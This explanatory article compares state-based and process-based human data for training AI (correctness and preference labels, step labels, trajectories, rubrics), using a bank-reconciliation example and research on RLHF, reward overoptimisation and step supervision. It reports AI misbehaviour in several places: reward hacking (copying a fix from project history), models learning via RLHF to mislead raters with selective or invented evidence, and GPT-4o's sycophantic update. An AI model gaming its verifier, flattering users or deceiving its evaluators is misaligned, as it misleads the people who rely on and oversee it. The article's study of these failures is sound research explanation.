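# State-based and process-based human data for training AI: labels, preference rankings, trajectories and rubrics compared

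## What separates state-based from process-based data?

People supply AI developers with two broad kinds of data for training models. State-based data records or judges a finished result, such as a document, an answer, a mark of right or wrong, or a choice between two answers. Process-based data records how someone does a piece of work or judges it, such as a recording of a task from start to finish, a mark on each step of a solution, or a list of the things an expert checks. Both matter most after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not yet reliably do what a user asks, so developers use human data to train it to do so.

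### How human data trains a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take an input and a good output, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the model more likely to produce that output. The same training procedure can be process-based or outcome-based, depending on what the target output contains. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used school arithmetic problems that came with written solutions. It classed fine-tuning on the whole written solution as process-based, and fine-tuning on the final number alone as outcome-based.

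Fine-tuning requires somebody to produce a good output, and it is often easier to recognise one. Reward models make use of that. A reward model learns from people's judgements and then scores outputs that nobody has looked at. In the most common version, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, a person reads two outputs and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score, and the probability it assigns to the person's choice depends only on the gap *d* between the chosen output's score and the other's:

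P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The probability P is 50% when the two outputs score the same and 88% when the chosen output scores two points higher. Training reduces the negative logarithm of P, averaged over all the pairs. This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen output scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes change the model's weights most. Other reward models don't need pairs. An outcome reward model learns from whole answers marked right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from marks on individual steps.

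In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual loop. A developer gives the model a task and a set of actions it may take, a grader scores what the model does, and an update to the weights makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many systems compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model passes three of eight attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. In the simplest form of the method, each pass then counts 0.625 in favour of what the model did on that attempt, and each failure counts 0.375 against. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which a model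 succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Fine-tuning has no such requirement, since one good example is enough to train on. Developers can use the same simulated workplace for both methods, either rewarding a model for its attempts there or saving the successful attempts and fine-tuning on them. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running.

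A verifier is whatever checks an attempt during training. It may be a set of tests for a computer program, a proof checker, or another model that judges the attempt. Some researchers also call a trained reward model a verifier. Verifiers have gaps, and a model in training tends to find them. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, a coding model might search a project's later history for the fix it was supposed to write and copy it.

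Precautions against hacking have become elaborate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on software tasks in which the developers tested each submission in a separate environment, so that the model's changes to its own workspace could not affect the verifier. They also deleted the later project history. A second model then read the submissions that had passed, and any it classed as successful hacks earned zero.

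### One reconciliation, six kinds of data

An accountant might have to reconcile a bank statement with a ledger, which means explaining every difference between the bank's figures and the company's own books. At the end of June, the statement shows a balance of $52,400 and the ledger shows $51,170. Four things account for the gap. The company has recorded a $1,900 payment to a supplier that has not yet cleared the bank. It has also recorded a $700 deposit that reached the bank too late for the statement. The bank charged a $60 fee that nobody entered in the ledger. A clerk typed a $450 payment into the ledger as $540.

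The accountant subtracts $1,900 from the bank's figure and adds $700, which gives $51,200. She then subtracts the $60 fee from the ledger's figure and adds back the $90 that the clerk overstated, which also gives $51,200.

The two ledger errors add up to a net $30, so a preparer in a hurry can also reach $51,200 improperly by writing "miscellaneous adjustment, $30" without finding either the fee or the typing error.

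Six people could now supply six different kinds of training data about this one job.

A checker with an answer key can label a report correct by confirming that its final balance is $51,200. The careful report and the hurried one both pass, so rewarding a model based on this label alone would not favor the careful method.

A senior accountant can supply a preference label by reading the two finished reports side by side and picking the careful one. He judges the whole report, so his choice separates two cases that the correctness label treats as the same. But the label doesn't record his reason, so a model trained on many such choices might learn that accountants dislike unexplained adjustments, or merely that they like longer reports.

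A reviewer can label each step of the hurried report. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is wrong in itself or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted every step before it as correct and every step from it onward as incorrect. Under this rule, the two adjustments to the bank's figure are correct and the miscellaneous $30 is incorrect. The closing balance of $51,200 also counts as incorrect, even though the number is right, because it depends on the $30 line.

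An accountant who does the job properly with recording software running produces a trajectory. She sorts both lists by amount and ticks off the matching pairs, which leaves a $540 payment in the ledger and a $450 payment at the bank. She notices that the two figures share the same digits, opens the supplier's invoice to see which is right, and posts the correction. Her finished report may not mention the invoice, but the recording shows that she opened it and the order in which she looked at things.

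A manager can write the task out as five parts: matching the entries that agree, listing what is left over on each side, explaining each leftover item, drafting the corrections, and computing the adjusted balance. Somebody can check the result of each part without redoing the others, and the last part combines the earlier results.

Finally, an expert can write a rubric that gives 5 points for stating an adjusted balance of $51,200, 3 for identifying the $450 payment entered as $540, and 2 for identifying the missing bank fee. A fourth criterion, with a weight of minus 4, covers the fault of forcing the two sides to agree with an unexplained figure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard way to turn such a list into a reward. The weights of the wanted properties that are present are added to the sizes of the weights for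 the faults that are absent, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights with their signs ignored, here 14. The careful report earns 14/14, or 1. The hurried report states the right balance but identifies neither the payment error nor the missing fee, and it contains the fault, so it earns 5/14, or about 0.36.

The hurried report is a made-up example, but models doing accounting work do get correct results while citing the wrong evidence. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry, and combine the entries into a balance sheet. In one closer analysis, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, an error that checking amounts alone would have missed. Stronger instructions about citation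 lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points.

The opposite failure was common too. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced a correct balance sheet 47% of the time when the researchers ran them through their own ledger software, but the balance sheet the model reported was correct only 7% of the time. Grading only the final sheet would have given no credit for much of this sound bookkeeping. About a third of the test cases also contained a deliberate contradiction between documents, and the right response was to flag the problem and produce no balance sheet. Making the numbers agree in those cases is a worse error than getting the arithmetic wrong.

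### Cai's definitions

Sean Cai, who writes about the market for training data, defined the two terms in early 2026 in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. He described state-based data as "static data that is rife with personal details", often what remains after reasoning is done. His examples are user inputs, user details, and work outputs that serve as end states for verification. Process-based data, as he defines it, covers trajectories, rubrics, written accounts of how people reason through their work, and environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises. One example is the document a manager leaves for an intern, with the goal of the job and the tools for reaching it.

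Cai restated the contrast in a conference talk later that year. In a published version of the talk, AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), a state is a row in a company's business software or a saved file, while process data covers the decisions that took a professional from a blank page to the finished output. Cai treats whether the work was real or staged to produce data as a separate question, and he ties the value of data to how easily someone can verify the result.

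Cai does not mention preference labels, but they are state-based, because a person choosing between two reports is judging finished outputs, regardless of how they were produced. Correctness labels are state-based for the same reason. Including both makes the category somewhat wider than Cai's, which emphasizes business records.

He also has a commercial interest in his claim that labs are short of process-based data. In the essay he offers to appraise data and help improve its collection, and in the talk he announced a business that helps companies earn money from their data and apply reinforcement learning. This does not invalidate his definitions, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence on how much each kind of data is worth.

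Cai associates state-based data with an outdated picture of training from 2023, in which models mainly learned to predict the next token. This looks too strong, because his own definition of state-based data includes the end states that a verifier checks attempts against. A developer who builds a practice environment from the accountant's recording still needs the correct answer, $51,200, to grade attempts. On privacy, Cai expects process-based data, once anonymised, to avoid most of the legal trouble that comes with personal records. But a raw recording of the reconciliation shows supplier names and amounts on every screen, so avoiding that trouble depends heavily on how well the recording is anonymised.

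### What the data records and what the reward pays for

The word "process" has two easily confused meanings in this field. Process-based data is a kind of record, while process supervision is a way of giving feedback in which the model gets a score for each step. Under outcome supervision, it gets one score for the final result. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining process and outcome supervision, describes outcome rewards as reliable when the verifier is trustworthy, but sparse and without direct information about which steps helped. It describes process rewards as denser, but notes that they usually come from a trained model that can be wrong.

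A developer can pair either kind of data with either kind of feedback. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model on the recording of the accountant at work, which involves no reward, and then train it on similar reconciliations, rewarding it only when the final balance is right. This combines process-based data with outcome supervision.

The reverse pairing also exists. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model by labeling every step of a solution with the verdict on its final answer. The model produces a score after each step, so a developer could use it to reward steps even though no person judged any of them. In the hurried reconciliation, this labeling would mark the miscellaneous $30 as correct because the balance came out right.

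*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the two forms of supervision by when the reward is given. It also warns that a reward model's name doesn't reliably indicate how its data was collected. The experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) separated the form of supervision from data collection by training three series of reward models on identical sets of solutions. One series received a larger reward model's judgements on each step, another received that model's judgements on whole solutions, and the third received a simple check of the final answer. Because the solutions were the same, any difference in performance had to come from the supervision.

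Writing out the reasoning does not make a method process-based either. In every condition that Uesato and colleagues tested, the model wrote its steps before its answer. The conditions differed in whether anyone supervised those steps.

Some kinds of data are partly state-based and partly process-based. A step label evaluates part of the process but, like other labels, carries little information. It marks the miscellaneous $30 as wrong without showing what the accountant should have done instead. Rubrics are harder to classify. Cai lists them under process-based data, and an expert who writes one does record how she judges, but she is usually judging a finished piece of work.

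Current accounting benchmarks follow that pattern. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), 42 accounting experts wrote tasks and rubrics, including 61 reconciliation tasks with an average of nearly 15 criteria each. Each criterion must grade only the final answer, not intermediate steps, and the grading model receives the task, the criterion and the final output, but not the trajectory. (Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, sells training data.) *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation of customer deposits, card payments and vendor credits, with 13 criteria that differ in importance. The agent must also leave the supplied files unchanged, a rule about conduct that a checker can test by looking at the folder afterwards.

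Rubrics can also score the steps that led to a result. The rubric in *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, scores the whole trajectory, with criteria such as whether the agent called the correct tool and avoided giving it unsafe inputs. For the reconciliation, an equivalent criterion would be whether the accountant opened the invoice before correcting the $540, which a grader could not determine from the finished report.

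You can classify any dataset by asking what it records and when someone or something judges the work. The answers for the reconciliation are below.

| Kind of data | What it records | When the work is judged |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | A verdict on one finished report | At the end |
| Preference label | The better of two finished reports | At the end |
| Step label | A verdict on each line of the working | After each step |
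| Trajectory | What the accountant saw and did, in order | Not until someone adds a verdict or a verifier |
| Decomposition | How the job divides and how the parts combine | At the end of each part, if someone checks it |
| Rubric | What an expert looks for and how much it counts | Usually at the end, sometimes along the way |

By these questions, a single project can contain both types of data. In the benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, the reference answers that accountants wrote for each task are state-based because they record finished results. The rubrics are process-based, though the judging happens at the end. The project also produced 11,520 trajectories by having nine AI models attempt every task eight times. These record the process in full detail, but AI models did the work, so the trajectories become human data only where a person marks or corrects them.

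## What do labels and preference rankings teach, and where do they stop working?

When a senior accountant picks a careful reconciliation over a hurried one, the choice records only which report was better. Enough of these choices can train a language model to do work that nobody knows how to score with a formula. They can also teach it habits that no rater wanted, and researchers have measured several ways this happens.

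### From a choice to a score

The usual formula for predicting a choice from the gap between two scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that people choose outputs in proportion to e^r, where r is an output's score. Someone comparing A with B then picks A with probability e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which simplifies to:

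P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

In this notation, the training loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Reducing this loss raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a gradient of size 1 − P on each score. The size is 0.27 if the reward model already scores the chosen output 1 point above the rejected one, and 0.73 if it scores the chosen output 1 point below.

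Only the gaps between scores affect predictions, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single score means nothing by itself. Giving each output one score also assumes that raters' preferences are consistent. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C, which predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Raters may well prefer C to A, because comparing those two draws their attention to a different feature.

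A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. A correctness label has the same limit and often carries far less. If a model passes a task once in 64 attempts, each label carries about 0.12 bits on average, because nearly all the labels record the expected failure. Rankings can carry more. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but many of them follow from the others, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

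None of those choices records the rater's reason. To show whether accountants prefer careful reports or merely longer ones, the dataset needs pairs in which the careful report is the shorter one, such as a short report that identifies the typing error and a long one that misses it. With few such pairs, a reward model can learn to score length and still predict most of the choices.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

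Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a modest number of human choices could train a modern neural network. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the true score from the learning system. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while the system learned from the model's scores, and they sent clips of the system's newest behaviour back to the contractors to compare.

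With 700 comparisons per robot task, the method nearly matched training on the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method matched ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. It was unclear how anyone could have written a formula to reward this behavior.

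Those raters judged movement rather than a final position, so their labels already contained a little information about the process. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single frames in robot tests with simulated raters, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same performance.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on the rankings then scored the language model's answers to 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. This sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

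OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

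### Raters disagree

The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so one labeller's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

Hiring experts may not raise agreement much. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Two competent readers can want different things from a summary, so some of this disagreement isn't error, and further training won't resolve it.

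Some of the noise also comes from asking people to choose when they have no preference. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators compared chatbot responses, with "neutral" as a third option. They chose neutral 44% of the time when judging which response was more harmful and 31% of the time when judging which was more helpful. Forcing a choice would have turned many of these neutral answers into noise. Even with this option, on items where at least two of the three annotators agreed, individual labels differed from the majority 20% of the time on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness.

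Better interfaces let raters record more than which option they prefer. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, and the reward model learned to score them equally. Other developers ask how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same RLHF textbook, describes an early eight-point scale at Anthropic that recorded this strength. But the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model, which discarded the extra detail. Lambert adds that few people have studied how small changes to an interface affect raters' choices.

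Another remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person comments on a model's output, the model uses the comment to rewrite the output several times, and the developers fine-tune on the rewrite that follows the comment best. Only large models could use such comments at the time, though model size is no longer much of an obstacle. When told to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

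He and colleagues measured how much annotators' reasons help predict their choices, and compared the reasons with a log of on-screen behaviour, which is cheaper to collect. Software recorded each annotator's mouse movements, clicks and scrolling. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. Both records are process-based data about judging. The researchers gave language models one to eight of a person's past judgements, with or without these records, and asked the models to predict that person's other choices. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

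| What the model saw of the annotator | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and interaction logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past choices, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons improved accuracy, but interaction logs lowered it. In the best setup, eight examples with reasons raised accuracy on harmlessness by 9.9 points, to 58.1%, and accuracy on helpfulness by 5.8 points. Each judgement took just under a minute and explaining it took around five more, while recording the logs took no extra time. He and colleagues suspect that the raw list of events was too noisy, and that a summary such as reading time per answer might work better.

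These gains are modest. Averaged over every setup, the predictions were not reliably better than always guessing each annotator's most frequent answer. The experiment used the reasons only as examples in a prompt, so it did not test how much they would improve a reward model trained on them.

AI raters are a cheaper way to remove visible disagreement, but they can do so by hiding it. The models in the table's first row were given no information about the annotator, so they were acting as ordinary AI judges. They answered "neutral" at most 4% of the time. A judge that never answers neutral could have scored at most 56% on harmlessness, so most of its errors there came from stating a preference where the person had none. A reward model trained on such labels would learn distinctions that people don't make.

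Training tends to erase even genuine disagreement among raters. If 60% of them prefer a formal tone, a Bradley–Terry model accurately represents this as a gap of 0.41 between the reward scores for formal and informal responses. But reinforcement learning maximises the score, so with enough optimisation the model will write formally for everyone.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones that people compared. Reinforcement learning favours any output that scores highly, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates. As training continues, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

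Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked both reward models' scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

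They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Let *d* be the square root of that divergence. One simple way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

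and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone by d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results with n up to 60,000.

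Larger reward models gave higher true scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

The problem also occurs in newer methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula above fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length, a well-known source of bias, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

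More comparisons help, but the returns shrink quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a larger model as the source of truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

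This weakens the case for using AI raters just to produce more comparisons. Which outputs the raters compare matters more. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their feedback at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Raters who saw the current behaviour could correct that. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found applies to comparisons collected in advance from a fixed model, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

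Developers collect comparisons in rounds. Lambert describes it as an important working assumption that the compared responses should come from the model in training or a close relative, and notes that Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2, its 2023 model.

The other common remedy is to limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moved away from its fine-tuned starting version. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Theoretical work by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the allowed drift, measured by KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

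### Raters reward what persuades them

Errors can come from the raters as well as from the reward model's imperfect copy of their judgments. Even a reward model that matched those judgments perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes, and a language model could then learn to exploit them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

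Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely made the models more correct. Wrong outputs also became harder to catch. In one version of the reading task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests but failed others.

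In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious problem with the reading result. The experiment's code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer setup, the model learned little, though it didn't trade accuracy for a higher score either.

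Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also accept that the general risk is real. Their critique makes the reading task weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the task is still a useful warning about a narrower situation. When neither the model nor whoever scores it can check the answer, the scorer can only reward how convincing it sounds. A reviewer who sees the finished reconciliation but not the bank statement is in much the same position.

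This criticism applies less to the programming result, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which means the result isn't strictly about preferences. They chose this rule because their raters checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each. An incomplete correctness label can therefore cause the same problem as a hasty rater.

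A clearer case came on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the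 users' positive response.

OpenAI had used user approval both as a reward in training and as a test before release, so the test was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the reward. The testers did better because they used a different standard. In response, OpenAI added specific tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

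Experts seem to help more here than with disagreement. The correct answers in the reading task, for instance, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Tools alone may help less, since the programming raters could run the code and still missed many errors. Lambert suggests a cheaper option, having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers, so that a model gains nothing by flattering the person who asked. Whether this works remains an open question. Automatic detection has not worked so far. A method that almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

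### What developers still use preferences for

Preferences work best when everything that matters is visible in the output and nobody can write down the right answer in advance. Tone, clarity, humour and the look of a picture fit that description, as does much of what people ask of chatbots. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts behind InstructGPT, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures and use their choices as training data.

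Even for tone, the GPT-4o update shows that what people like in the moment can differ from what serves them well. Developers now tend to treat liking as one signal among several. In its 2025 account, OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. It said that how these signals are weighted helps shape the final model. Where an expert can list what a good answer contains, a rubric score can also replace a preference score.

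Automatic checks now also produce some preference pairs, without a person comparing the responses. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For instruction following, Lambert gives the example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer asks a model for the poem with and without that rule, and marks the version that follows the rule as better.

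People still make many of the comparisons. Lambert describes contracts, as of 2026, in which a supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers often discard much of the early batches while they refine the instructions, and hope the model improves by the fourth or fifth week. Many newer teams skip this and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. The leading labs have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI raters. Lambert reports that the other main use of human effort is writing prompts and difficult tasks for models to train on.

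## Does marking each step work better than marking the answer?

Researchers have tested this question mainly on mathematics problems. A program can check the final answer at almost no cost, and a person can mark each step of the working, so researchers can train models both ways on the same problems. The first two experiments to do this seemed to support opposite conclusions.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

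Uesato and colleagues published the first comparison in 2022, using a language model with 70 billion parameters and school arithmetic problems from a dataset called GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong number. They also measured reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one step that people judged wrong. In one of their examples, a model had to find how many face masks someone uses in two days. It worked out that the person uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled 6 to get the right answer, 12.

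The most outcome-based method started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right number, then repeated the cycle. For the most process-based method, they fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions that come with the dataset. When they took each model's most common answer from 96 attempts, final-answer error was 23.5% for the outcome-based method and 22.3% for the process-based method. But reasoning error was 19.8% for the outcome-based method and 11.4% for the process-based method. The outcome-based method needed only one to four tokens of human data per problem, while the process-based method needed hundreds.

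The researchers then trained two kinds of reward model to choose among the 96 attempts. One learned from final answers and the other from 9,856 step labels that people had given to 1,560 solutions. Because there were so few step labels, the researchers started the step-trained model from the weights of the answer-trained one. They also used both kinds to provide the reward in further training.

| How the model learned | What the reward model that chose its answers learned from | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
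|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt, then reward for right answers | Answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five-example prompt, then reward from an answer-trained reward model | Answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then reward for right answers | Answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions only | Answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions only | Steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reward from a step-trained reward model | Steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

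Most of the gap between the 12.4% reasoning error in the first row and the 3.8% in the last seems to come from the human-written solutions, which are process-based data, and little of it from the step labels. The model in the third row trained directly on final answers after starting on human solutions, and its reasoning error was 3.7%. This weakens the claim by Uesato and colleagues, who emphasise the gap, that 12.4% is the best reasoning error from training directly on final answers. The measurements are also rough, since people checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake.

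The answer-trained reward model learned only from final answers, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. Rewarding a model with these scores therefore worked much like rewarding it for sound steps, which explains the result in the second row. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad reasoning leads to a good result more often in other fields.

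### 800,000 step labels

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a much larger experiment. It used MATH, a harder set of problems, and models built on GPT-4. Labellers read model-written solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

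The researchers tested only how well a reward model could pick a correct solution from a large pool, and did not further train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the answer-trained reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the size of the pool. On recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for the vote. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that step labels improve results on MATH by about 8% over answer labels, and that matching this gain would take about eight times as much pretraining compute.

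On the easiest problems, the answer-trained reward model became slightly less accurate as the pool of solutions grew. Larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the model rates highly. This is the same overoptimisation that affects models of human preference. The step-trained model did not have this problem.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get a single score for each solution, the estimated probability that every step is correct. If the reward model gives each of ten steps a 0.95 chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.95^10, or 0.60. Lowering just one of those steps to 0.2 cuts the score to 0.13. Multiplying also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.95 score only 0.36, barely more than the 0.32 for a ten-step solution with one step at 0.5. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but the choice made little difference, as every version they tried scored between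 77.4% and 78.2%.

People labelled each solution only up to its first mistake, which kept the comparison between step labels and answer labels simple. Both show whether a solution is correct, and step labels also show where the first mistake is in an incorrect one. Stopping there also limited the labelling work, since someone without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

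Marking the location of the first mistake is most useful on hard problems, where right-or-wrong labels carry little information. If only 5% of a model's solutions are correct, each right-or-wrong label carries about 0.29 bits on average, while the position of the first mistake in a ten-step solution can carry up to 3.3 bits. A reward model trained only on right-or-wrong labels has to infer which step caused the error.

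### A controlled comparison

The large experiment did not isolate the effect of step labels. The answer-trained reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, and the researchers chose the solutions in the two training sets differently. Checking only answers also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

The comparison of three series of reward models, described earlier, separates these effects. The large reward model trained on step labels replaced human labellers, and the models that learned from it had used about 200 times less pretraining compute. Each of these smaller models trained on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, then chose among 500 solutions to each test problem.

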